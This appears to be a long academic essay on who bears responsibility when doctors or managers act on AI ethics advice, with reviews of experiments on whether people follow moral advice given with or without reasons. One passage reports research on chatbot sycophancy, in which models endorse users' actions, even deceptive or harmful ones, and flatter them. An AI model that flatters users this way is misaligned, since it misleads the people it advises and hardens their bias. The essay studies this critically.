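Suppose the doctor follows the tool's recommendation and ventilates the woman for seven days, and she recovers. When she can speak again, she tells him that she had discussed pneumonia with her family physician and had still wanted to refuse the ventilator, so he has treated her against her will. She might blame the doctor, the hospital that bought the tool or the company that built it, and each of them can blame the others.

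### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make blame or praise appropriate. Philosophers usually require that the person had control, meaning that they could decide freely and had other options, and that they knew the relevant facts about what they were doing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, because he couldn't see the hole or react in time.

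The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the user along with the instructions. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what a lit candle can do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that learning machines disrupt this arrangement. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The passengers didn't control the lift. The manufacturer designed it to change its own settings and couldn't have predicted what it would do that day. The error wasn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody had enough control over the machine's behaviour to deserve the blame for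 it.

With most ethics tools, unlike the lift, a person decides what to do with the output. Matthias considers having an expert check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects this remedy. The program is meant for places without a pathologist, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always there to check it. The doctor's situation is a little better, since he is at the bedside with or without a tool. But he may be consulting the tool because no ethicist is available at night and he doubts his own judgement. He can overrule the tool, but he may not be able to tell when he should.

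### From responsibility to reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that a human decision-maker who knows the reasons behind the system's recommendation can close the responsibility gap.

1. When a decision could do serious moral harm, there should be someone whom it would be right to blame for it.
2. When a machine decides alone, there is often no such person, so a human in the loop should receive the machine's recommendation and make the final decision.
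3. That human is responsible only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.
4. Without the reasons for the recommendation, they often aren't in that position, so the system should supply them.

Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager whose hiring system ranks a Black woman called April low because of her race and sex. If nobody is to blame, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when so many people contributed to the system. She deserves an explanation and someone to resent, who can admit the wrong and make amends. Blame also gives Herbert an incentive to be careful. Baum and colleagues allow that compensation might sometimes justify leaving a responsibility gap, but money alone probably wouldn't satisfy the woman with pneumonia, who would want somebody to admit that her refusal counted.

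The second step depends on how much developers can foresee. Baum and colleagues point out that so many people may contribute to a system that no one can be singled out as responsible. Even a well-tested system can fail when unusual features combine, and the developers may have built the least biased system possible. Nobody may be to blame for a particular bad output, then, but this doesn't excuse a company that knows its tool sometimes misreads directives and sells it without a warning. Baum and colleagues also accept exceptions to the claim that a human should decide, for decisions with very low stakes or almost no time.

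The third step, the knowledge condition, depends on one action having many descriptions. A woman who flips a switch may be turning on the light and also, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocuting her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Similarly, the doctor knows that he is ordering a ventilator, but he may not know that he is overriding a refusal the patient meant to cover pneumonia.

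### When the person and the system disagree

The fourth step is clearest when Herbert disagrees with the system. Suppose he reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. He has good but not conclusive reasons: she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and experience abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. A watchdog Herbert trusts has accredited it, but he knows that such systems can have hidden faults. The system may be wrong because of a bug or a bias, or it may have found a pattern he missed, such as that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which. Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice will be arbitrary either way. He can't pursue his goal of hiring the best person if he doesn't know which option serves it, so he isn't directly responsible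 for the decision.

They concede that Herbert could decide by comparing track records, if he knew the system's was better than his. Such records are hard to compile in hiring, and even harder for ethics tools because there is no answer key to score them against. This part of the argument is therefore more persuasive for ethics tools than for the hiring case it was built on.

If Herbert could see the system's reasons, he could work out where he disagrees with it. They might differ about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how a fact bears on the decision. In one variation, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's reasoning, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. Once he knows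 how the system used the bribe, he can accept or reject its reasoning, and he is responsible for the result even if he chooses badly. Learning only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe would help him less, because he still wouldn't know whether the bribe counted against her or merely cancelled her degree.

The same distinction matters for the directive. Suppose the doctor is inclined to honour it and the tool recommends ventilating. The recommendation may rest on the story about the brother, taken as evidence that the refusal doesn't apply to curable infections. In that case, a call to the family physician could overturn it. Or the tool may have given the refusal full weight but survival more. Then the call would change nothing, and the doctor would have to consider whether survival can ever outweigh a competent refusal. A two-column list of the refusal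 and the story about the brother wouldn't show which of these explanations was right, so reasons-only output doesn't necessarily provide the kind of reasons that Baum and colleagues want.

### Whether deciding blind is an excuse

Baum and colleagues hold that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination if he had good grounds for trusting the system and couldn't see why it rejected April. This view seems to reward ignorance, since a doctor who feared blame would do best to choose a tool that never gave reasons. Their account partly avoids this problem because responsibility requires only that people be in a position to know, so a doctor who leaves an available explanation unread is still responsible. They also accept that people can be indirectly responsible for what they do in ignorance if the ignorance is their own fault.

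But deciding without knowing the reasons can also be wrong in itself. A pharmacist who gives a patient an unlabelled bottle may not know that it contains the wrong drug, but he knows that the bottle has no label. Likewise, a doctor who ventilates a patient on an unexplained recommendation knows that he is setting aside a written refusal for reasons he couldn't state. That is enough to blame him, even if the recommendation turns out to be right, unless he had no reasonable alternative. Usually he could have read the directive closely, asked the daughter more about it or phoned a colleague.

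Herbert has a better excuse, because rereading the applications wouldn't reveal a bias hidden in the system. The fourth step of the argument therefore works best when a recommendation depends on information or patterns that only the tool has, such as a statistical prediction of what a patient would want. It works less well when everything relevant is in the patient's file.

*Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI decision support for clinicians, describes a harder case. A clinician disagrees with a system's recommendation of surgery instead of radiotherapy but follows it because the system has always been right before. The patient suffers significant harm because her state of health made surgery risky. The article asks whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable. Unlike the pharmacist, the clinician had a reason to defer, so it would be harsh to blame her for trusting the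 system in general. But if she knew about the patient's condition, she could have checked whether the system had taken it into account.

Aristotle's account of responsibility ties blame to voluntary action by someone who knows the circumstances and can deliberate about them. This suggests that users can't pass their responsibility on to an artificial moral adviser, which doesn't meet these conditions. The adviser may even increase their responsibility by drawing their attention to things they had missed. A doctor who had never heard about a patient's brother might have an excuse for ignoring him, but he loses it once the tool lists the brother's death as a consideration.

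Some philosophers defend extending blame to AI systems. Wasserziehr objects in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. Blaming the tool would also do little for the patient, since it can't compensate her or face a disciplinary hearing.

### Justifying the decision and explaining the system

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think the demand for explanations is misdirected. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Suppose John gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for an infection he may have caught. His motive explains his action but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that people affected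 by an AI system's decision mainly need normative reasons.

Babic and colleagues argue that an explanation of the system is neither sufficient nor necessary for an ethical decision. They imagine a fully transparent program that allocates donor organs by accepted criteria, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this program would make people trust it less. Conversely, doctors can justify giving paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. An American appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without asking what actually motivated her. Similarly, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney needs a moral defence of the ranking, in terms of medical need, likely benefit and fairness. Babic and colleagues think that people should supply this defence, and doubt that a machine should, at least at present.

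Babic and colleagues disagree most directly with Baum and colleagues about existing methods of explanation. One method, LIME, approximates a complex model with a simple one that behaves similarly for cases close to the one in question. Baum and colleagues consider this a good starting point because the reasons people give for their own actions are also simplifications. Babic and colleagues call it a rationalisation. The simple model fitted to one rejected loan applicant may weight factors differently from the model fitted to another, and neither shows how the original model works.

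A justification is usually more useful to the doctor than an explanation. The woman wants to know why it was right to ventilate her, and an account of how the program works wouldn't answer that. Herbert, like the nurses in Byrnes and Robinson's case, could also use a reason that played no part in the recommendation, as long as he checked that it was true. One such reason might be that people like April tend to leave early.

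However, judging each decision on its merits could miss the discrimination that worried Baum and colleagues. A biased system might rank Black women low and then list a real weakness for each of them. Herbert could justify every rejection while white men with the same weaknesses got through. To discover this, he would have to know what produced the rankings or compare many of them. Babic and colleagues recommend looking at the pattern of results. In one of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, then learns that Black patients are four times as likely to be refused treatment, possibly because their illness is harder to identify. They also admit that an appeal judge would care about the trial judge's motives if there were evidence of a bribe.

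Their account also leaves open whom to blame. They say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy, but someone can make an unjustified decision through excusable ignorance. We still need the knowledge condition to identify who deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a human in the loop gives victims someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

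Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters and told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money.

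Elish, like Baum and colleagues, discusses the 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Baum and colleagues call the driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one, and they consider having an easily identified candidate an advantage of keeping a human in the loop. Elish considers it a danger, because people may blame whoever is easiest to identify and overlook those with equal or greater control.

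An ethics tool could put a doctor in the same position. Suppose the hospital allows him ninety seconds per recommendation and makes him write a defence only when he disagrees. He can formally refuse, but he has little real control. Giving him the tool's reasons wouldn't solve this, since he has no time to check them. It could even make things worse for him, because the hospital could later prove that the decisive consideration was on his screen. If a hospital wants its doctors to be responsible for these decisions, it also has to give them time, access to further information and permission to disagree.

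Giving only reasons may also shift blame from the developer to the user. A company whose tool recommended ventilation has to defend that recommendation, but if the tool only listed considerations, the company can reply that the doctor decided. This reply is fair if the list was good and the doctor had time to think. But the company still controlled the list, so if the tool left out the brother and the doctor had no reason to ask about him, the people who built or tested the tool bear some responsibility.

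Baum and colleagues argue that even with a human in the loop, developers can be indirectly responsible if they should have done more. They add that the human is well placed to notice when a system malfunctions. This safeguard is weaker when a tool gives only reasons, because omissions are hard to notice. A developer who withholds the verdict so that users can exercise their own judgement should therefore test for omissions and tell users what the tool tends to leave out. Without such tests, withholding the verdict looks more like a way to avoid blame, however the courts treat liability.

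### Answering for the outcome and for the process

*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that talk of responsibility obscures the complexity of moral situations, and proposes a more varied moral vocabulary. For ethics tools, it helps to separate accountability for the outcome (what the decision did to people) from accountability for the process (how someone reached it). Suppose the doctor phones the family physician, who misremembers the conversation and says that the patient never mentioned pneumonia. The doctor then ventilates her against her wishes. He can defend how he decided, but he or the hospital may still owe her an apology. If he had instead obeyed the tool without thinking and happened to do what she wanted, the outcome would have been good, but he could not defend how he decided.

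Babic and colleagues think that a justification can appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, depending on the context. They think a lottery might be an acceptable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency but would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs. They also imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, notices a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. Even if the final group of patients is balanced, the hospital still has to explain why it changed the rule halfway through.

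Process matters especially in ethical decisions because the outcome often can't show whether the decision was right. The woman's recovery shows that the ventilator worked, but not whether the doctor should have used it. Even her anger doesn't settle whether he decided badly, given what he could have known that night.

A reasoning trail could help with accountability for how a decision was made. It could show which considerations the tool presented and which facts it lacked. If the trail is faithful, which only testing can establish, it could also show how the tool reached its output. But it would not show how the doctor decided, so he would have to record what he read, what he checked and why he agreed, preferably before he knew how the patient had fared.

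The trail would help much less with accountability for the outcome, because it can't make up for an unwanted week on a ventilator. It might help divide the blame afterwards, though. If the tool advised the doctor to ask the family physician what the directive was meant to cover, and the doctor had time to call but didn't, he can't blame the developer for that.

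## Experiments on moral advice with and without reasons

Baum and colleagues want people to see the reasons behind a recommendation so that they can find where they disagree with it, and Hills does not object to advice that the recipient assesses critically. Both positions favour giving reasons with a recommendation, but only if people use the reasons. People who do should follow good arguments more often than poor ones, and should probably respond differently to advice without an argument. Researchers have tested this by giving people invented dilemmas with advice and varying the reasons given for it. Two teams found that adding good reasons made people no more likely to follow the advice. A third reported a large effect, but its main measure is hard to interpret.

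### The footbridge with and without an argument

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In May 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl put this dilemma to 1,269 people, and they reported the results in 2025. Each participant read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, and the researchers credited it either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. The advice came from transcripts of ChatGPT's answers in December 2022. When the advice bore ChatGPT's name, these shares of people approved of pushing:

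| | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With an argument** | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| **Without an argument** | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a large influence, and adding an argument didn't increase it. The gap was wider for advice without an argument, though that could be chance. If the participants were spread evenly over the eight combinations, each percentage is based on about 160 people, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of adding an argument runs from 25 points less influence to 3 points more. So the argument may have weakened the advice, but it is unlikely to have strengthened it much. Arguments didn't increase the moral advisor's influence either.

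Krügel and colleagues attribute this to the relief that advice brings. Choosing between killing one person and letting five die is unpleasant, and any recommendation makes the dilemma easier to escape, whether or not it comes with an argument and whoever gives it. If this explanation is right, displaying reasons beside a recommendation won't turn decisive use into evaluative use, because people who want to escape a dilemma have no motive to read them.

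One of the four experiments in Wolff's (2026) dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, fits this explanation poorly. Participants made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. Having already chosen, they should have had less need for advice to get them out of the dilemma. Yet they were much less likely to stick to their decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they had chosen to sacrifice someone for the greater good. Relief might still play a part, since having to decide a second time could reopen the dilemma, but participants weren't simply taking the first answer offered, because they already had one.

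The footbridge percentages also compare people who got opposite advice, so they don't show how much either kind changed what people would have thought without advice. The two kinds may not be equally effective. In another of Wolff's experiments, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice against the sacrifice reliably led more people to refuse it, while advice in favour had little effect. All of this advice came with an explanation, so explanations evidently don't make every recommendation persuasive. Some people may have moral convictions that a few sentences can't change.

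The experiment's age also matters. ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks when it produced the transcripts, so a current chatbot might well argue better. Many participants in May 2023 would also have had little experience of ChatGPT's mistakes. If Krügel and colleagues are right about relief, better arguments wouldn't have changed the result, but their experiment can't confirm that.

### Good reasons and absurd reasons

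*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines whether people who follow a language model's advice are deferring to it or find its reasons convincing, though people can also do a bit of both. Because few people will ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, the study used everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza or go out of one's way to pick up litter.

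Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference. If people defer, the advice should be more persuasive when they think well of the adviser, and a bare recommendation should be as persuasive as one with reasons. They ran three studies:

1. Everyone read advice that a language model had written, but some believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, yet the advice was equally persuasive under either label.
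2. Participants first dealt with a working language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. They then read moral advice presented as the same model's reply. Neither the model's earlier performance nor how far people trusted it affected how persuasive this advice was.
3. The model supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

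The first sign of deference was therefore missing and the second was present. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one response at a time, without asking whether the adviser has been reliable and without needing good reasons, though they may reject an obviously silly reply. The researchers describe this attitude as "this advice seems good enough" and consider it the wrong one to take towards moral advice.

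I'm not sure the third study shows deference. Everyone already knows the reasons for picking up litter, so a bare recommendation to do it could remind people of those reasons, and they might then weigh them and agree. They would be just as persuaded as people who had read the reasons on the screen, without having deferred. To rule this out, researchers would need a case in which participants can't supply the decisive reason themselves. The woman with pneumonia is such a case, because a recommendation to ventilate her can't remind a doctor of her brother if the doctor has never heard about him.

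The result for absurd reasons is more encouraging, if it holds up, because it suggests that people read the reasons they are given. But it shows only that they can reject nonsense. A tool is more likely to mislead the doctor with an argument that sounds sensible, such as the claim that the directive covered only permanent dependence on a machine. That argument would seem good enough, and he would discover that it was false only by phoning the family physician.

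The second study raises a different worry, because participants had just watched the model give poor advice and this made no measurable difference to what they did with the next reply. Even Sliwa, who defends moral testimony, thinks people need some reason to consider an adviser reliable. People who behave like these participants have the disadvantages of deference but lack the selectiveness that is supposed to justify it.

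### An experiment in which reasons seemed to matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached a different result with 165 participants in Russia. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant answers after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. Participants judged eighteen life-and-death dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem. A control group answered without hearing anyone else, and a second group answered on a video call with six actors. The other two groups believed that an autonomous AI was doing the task alongside them, but an assistant was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. One of these groups (41 people) heard only an answer, while the other (42 people) also heard one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to the number of lives saved. On twelve of the dilemmas,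 the actors or the voice gave an answer that went against common moral norms.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the average distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, treating a low score as a sign of conformity. The average score was 1.56 for people who heard only the AI's answers, 1.23 for those who also heard its reasons and 1.12 for those who faced the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large (a standardised effect of 0.80), but the difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority wasn't significant. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does, and more than an AI that gives none.

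This conclusion depends on what the predicted answers were. Venerina and colleagues report that they derived them from the control group, but also that the scripted answers opposed the control group's. If both statements are correct, a low score means that people answered much as they would have alone, and the AI had less influence when it gave reasons.

Participants rated each action from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"). Suppose, for example, that the control group rated pushing the man a 2, while the AI's answer amounted to a 5.

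| Participant's rating | Distance from the control group | Distance from the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ignores the AI) | 0 | 3 |
| 5 (follows the AI) | 3 | 0 |

A score of 0 means complete independence if the control group is the baseline and complete conformity if the AI's answers are.

Venerina and colleagues may well have measured from the scripted answers and described the baseline badly. They refer to the reference answers as contradicting most participants' own opinions, which fits the script and not the control group. Interviews with some participants also support their reading. People who heard reasons tended to credit the AI with knowledge of ethics, while people who heard only answers called it undertrained or soulless. But this explanation of the baseline is a guess, and the paper has other inconsistencies. In the methods section, Venerina and colleagues describe the answers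 as binary choices, but the average distance between choices scored 0 or 1 could never exceed 1, so the index must come from the five-point scale in the appendix. They also call the scripted answers deontological, meaning that the answers put duties above consequences, but suggest in the discussion that the AI's reasoning led people towards utilitarian decisions. Unless they clarify the baseline, their index is weak evidence that reasons increase conformity.

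Venerina and colleagues also asked participants to write down each answer after saying it aloud. In the group with human actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were only going along with the others in public. The figure was 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI that didn't. They infer that people who heard the AI's reasons really changed their minds. But the figures would fit equally well if the AI had no influence, because someone who ignored it would also say and write the same thing.

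In the interviews, a participant who heard the AI's reasons admitted that there had been "something of a hint" but felt that they had made the decision alone. Venerina and colleagues connect this with an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which people followed ChatGPT's advice and underestimated its influence on them. A doctor's sincere statement that he made up his own mind is therefore poor evidence that he used the tool evaluatively.

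### Why the results might differ

If Venerina and colleagues measured conformity correctly, their result conflicts with the other two. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

| | Krügel and colleagues | Landes and colleagues, third study | Venerina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemmas** | The footbridge | Everyday choices between self-interest and altruism | Eighteen life-and-death dilemmas |
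| **Form of the advice** | Text credited to ChatGPT or a moral advisor | Text presented as a language model's reply | A synthetic voice that answered before the participant |
| **Reported effect of adding good reasons** | No increase in influence | No increase in influence | More conformity, on an index with an unclear baseline |

I think the most plausible explanation is that the AI in the Russian experiment kept giving answers that sounded wrong. Either answer to the footbridge dilemma is defensible, so a bare recommendation doesn't discredit the adviser. But an AI that repeatedly contradicts common moral norms without explanation soon seems broken, which is how several participants described it. One or two sentences about an ethical principle could persuade people that its answers had some merit. The setting may also have contributed, because participants had to answer aloud, straight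 after the AI and in front of a researcher, and a short argument helped them defend their answers.

If this explanation is right, reasons have little effect when advice already seems acceptable and more when it conflicts with what the person believes. Suppose the doctor is inclined to honour the directive, and the tool recommends ventilating. He might take a bare recommendation for a malfunction, but a fluent argument for it might change his mind. Whether that change is an improvement depends on the argument, and none of these experiments tested whether people can tell a sound argument from a plausible but wrong one. Researchers could test the explanation itself by giving people conventional and unconventional advice, each with and without reasons.

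### Human and machine experts

Across four studies with 2,604 participants, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found that people expressed a significant aversion to machines as moral advisers. But what people say about an adviser doesn't necessarily predict whether they will follow it.

In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI experts in a simulation in which 428 participants played drone operators. In one scenario, toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory, and the drone could deliver gas masks to only one place. A participant might have to choose between an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 per cent chance of saving 87 and a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. In the other scenario, the operator had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, and the numbers referred to people on the ground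 who might die. Participants made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each.

Some participants made the choice themselves with the expert's advice, while others could only veto the expert's decision. The second arrangement resembles the hospital software that orders the ventilator unless the doctor steps in.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human expert's, although the researchers had expected people to rely less on the AI. Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable. So even people who have moral reservations about a machine may do what it recommends.

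The drone decisions differ from most ethical dilemmas, though, because they are partly arithmetic. The three options for the gas masks would save about 28, 44 and 44 people on average, and someone with 30 seconds to work this out might sensibly trust a computer to do it. The remaining choice, between a safer rescue and a riskier one that could save more people, is a moral one. The experts recommended the option most likely to succeed in two of every four decisions and the option with the highest average in the other two. Neither expert gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed bad advice from the AI.

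When a dilemma involves no such calculation, the machine's advantage seems to disappear. Landes and colleagues found that advice was equally persuasive whether people thought it came from a language model or a philosopher. Across Wolff's four experiments, AI and human advice also had similar effects in both everyday and life-and-death dilemmas.

In *A moral Turing test*, a series of Google DeepMind experiments by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance, but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral scenarios they preferred the machine's. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if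 they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had.

Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI, but people may also conclude that a machine wrote a justification because they dislike it. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that they may have expected it from an AI. A justification's length, typing errors and use of "I" also affected how often people agreed with it, although none of these bears on whether an argument is sound. Since participants rated justifications rather than making decisions, the study doesn't show whether these features would also change what people do.

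If machine-written reasons are at least as convincing as human ones in hard cases, ethics tools can give people reasons they will accept, but people may not check those reasons. If a hospital displayed well-written reasons beside every recommendation, its doctors might agree more confidently without investigating any more often than before.

### The missing comparison

In all these experiments, the adviser or expert either recommended an option or justified a choice. No experiment gave people considerations for and against and then let them decide. No published experiment appears to compare giving people only reasons with giving them a recommendation on a moral decision, or to test a Socratic assistant of the kind Lara and Deckers proposed. Researchers have made similar comparisons for factual tasks, but these can't show what happens when there is no agreed answer.

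Wolff came closest, in an experiment that gave participants advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, most participants chose the option they recommended. When they disagreed, participants were guided by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, rather than by which adviser was human. Two opposing recommendations partly resemble a list of considerations on both sides, because the person can't just do as they are told. The result suggests that disagreement between advisers makes people pay attention to what each recommends. But participants might have picked whichever recommendation matched their first reaction and then called it helpful. Each adviser also endorsed an option, which a for-and-against design avoids.

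An AI can also take part in a group discussion, where it can ask questions and raise objections as a Socratic assistant would. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups decided whether to program a self-driving car to put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups had an AI teammate and others had only people. Comparing them shows the effect of the AI's presence, but not whether the AI should give a verdict.

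A direct test would randomly assign people to get no help, considerations only, a bare recommendation, a recommendation with reasons, or Socratic questions. Measuring success would be harder, because there are no agreed correct answers to check against. Researchers could instead have the tool make a factual error, such as misquoting the directive when the correct wording is in the patient's file, and record who notices. They could also leave a consideration off the list and see whether people given only considerations were any better at finding it. A month later, they could present a related case, such as the dialysis refusal, to test whether people had gained the understanding that Hills describes.

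Reasons-only output might not do well in such a test. People might count the considerations on each side, or adopt whichever came first. Landes and colleagues' participants seem to have accepted advice that looked good enough, and a reader could treat a list of considerations the same way. No one has yet tested whether people weigh moral considerations for themselves when a tool gives no verdict.

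### Advice that flatters the user

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what the adviser would recommend, but in ordinary use the recommendation depends partly on how the user describes the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, point out that a chatbot can't investigate what the user has left out and judges the dilemma as presented. To test how stable its judgements are, they take 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrite each one. The underlying conflict stays the same, so a sound adviser should give the same verdict on every version. Some rewrites change only the wording, some change the point of view, and others add a cue that could influence the verdict, such as a hint of the writer's own position, a mention of what other people think, or language that casts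 the writer as the victim.

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them. In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues examined it in eleven language models and in experiments with more than 2,400 people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In the experiments, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering advice as better and trusted its source more.

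This matters for the philosophical argument for taking advice. In Sliwa's example, Tom and Sara consult a friend about their wedding, and she is useful only if she is willing to say no. A sycophantic chatbot would probably tell them that asking his parents for more money was fair. They would be worse off than if they had asked nobody, because they would still be biased but would now feel that they had checked their judgment.

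A user may agree with a chatbot because the chatbot first agreed with the user, which complicates the evidence on deference. Random assignment rules this out in the experiments with assigned advice. But in records of real conversations, a high rate of agreement could mean that people adopt the chatbot's views, that the chatbot adopts theirs, or both.

A tool that gives only reasons can still be sycophantic. Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot for considerations and writes that the hospital is letting her mother die because of an old form. The chatbot could list four considerations in favour of ventilating and one against, without recommending either option. A two-column layout helps only if the system fills the column the user won't like as thoroughly as the other. Developers can test for this by having people on opposite sides of a dispute describe it to the system, then comparing the lists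 they get.

### What hypothetical dilemmas can and cannot show

Invented dilemmas let researchers hold everything constant except the advice. Krügel and colleagues could attribute a gap of 43 or 54 points to the advice because they had varied it themselves. Records of real decisions don't support such a conclusion as easily, because people who consult a tool may differ from those who don't, and the cases they bring to it differ too. Invented dilemmas are also the only ethical way to give people deliberately absurd advice about whether someone should live or die.

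The main weakness of these experiments is that participants' decisions have no real consequences. A participant who approves of pushing a man off a bridge doesn't have to do it or face his family afterwards. With real consequences, people might think harder, in which case the experiments exaggerate how readily they defer. They might also be more anxious to escape the decision, as the relief explanation implies, in which case the experiments understate it. Tolmeijer and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a realistic simulation, uncertain outcomes and a time limit, partly because earlier research had found that people respond differently to ethical decisions in more realistic settings. Cheng and colleagues went further in one experiment by having people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, but they measured what participants intended to do about it, not whether they did it.

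A written dilemma also contains all the facts participants will get, so in a typical experiment they can only think about the advice and then accept or reject it. The doctor can reread the directive, question the daughter and phone the family physician, and this kind of checking is much of what distinguishes evaluative use from decisive use. Experiments like these can detect whether people respond to the quality of an argument, but not whether advice stops people from looking for the fact that would overturn it. That may be the more dangerous effect for a hospital.

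Most participants also consult the adviser only once, for a few minutes. They know nothing of its track record except what the researchers provide, and they have no time to lose a skill. Vallor's worry about moral deskilling is about years of use. Testing it would require measuring the same people repeatedly, including how well they handle a difficult case without the tool.

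## Experiments that withhold the recommendation

Researchers have tested something like reasons-only output on questions with known answers, but not on moral decisions. The questions include how much a house sold for and whether an injured patient needs blood. Some participants get a recommendation and others get only evidence, and the researchers check everyone's answers against the correct ones. Much of this work responds to Miller, who thinks a decision aid should help people test their own ideas instead of giving an answer and justifying it.

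### How the for-and-against design works

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then explains it. Prudence asks what you plan to do, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Yet most decision aids that explain their recommendations work like Bluster.

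The for-and-against design works like Prudence. Miller's example is a program that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion:

1. The program filters out unlikely diagnoses. Out of seven, it might highlight three, without indicating a favourite.
2. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The program displays the evidence on both sides. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against.
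4. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way, or compares two of them.
5. The doctor combines this evidence with their own knowledge and decides.

Miller bases these steps on abductive reasoning, in which people notice something puzzling, think of possible explanations, look for evidence that bears on each, and settle on one until new evidence turns up. Once a program recommends a diagnosis of melanoma, the doctor stops asking what is wrong with the patient and starts asking why the program gave that diagnosis. The usual explanation also gives only the evidence for the recommended option and against the others, so a doctor who suspects something else isn't shown the evidence for it.

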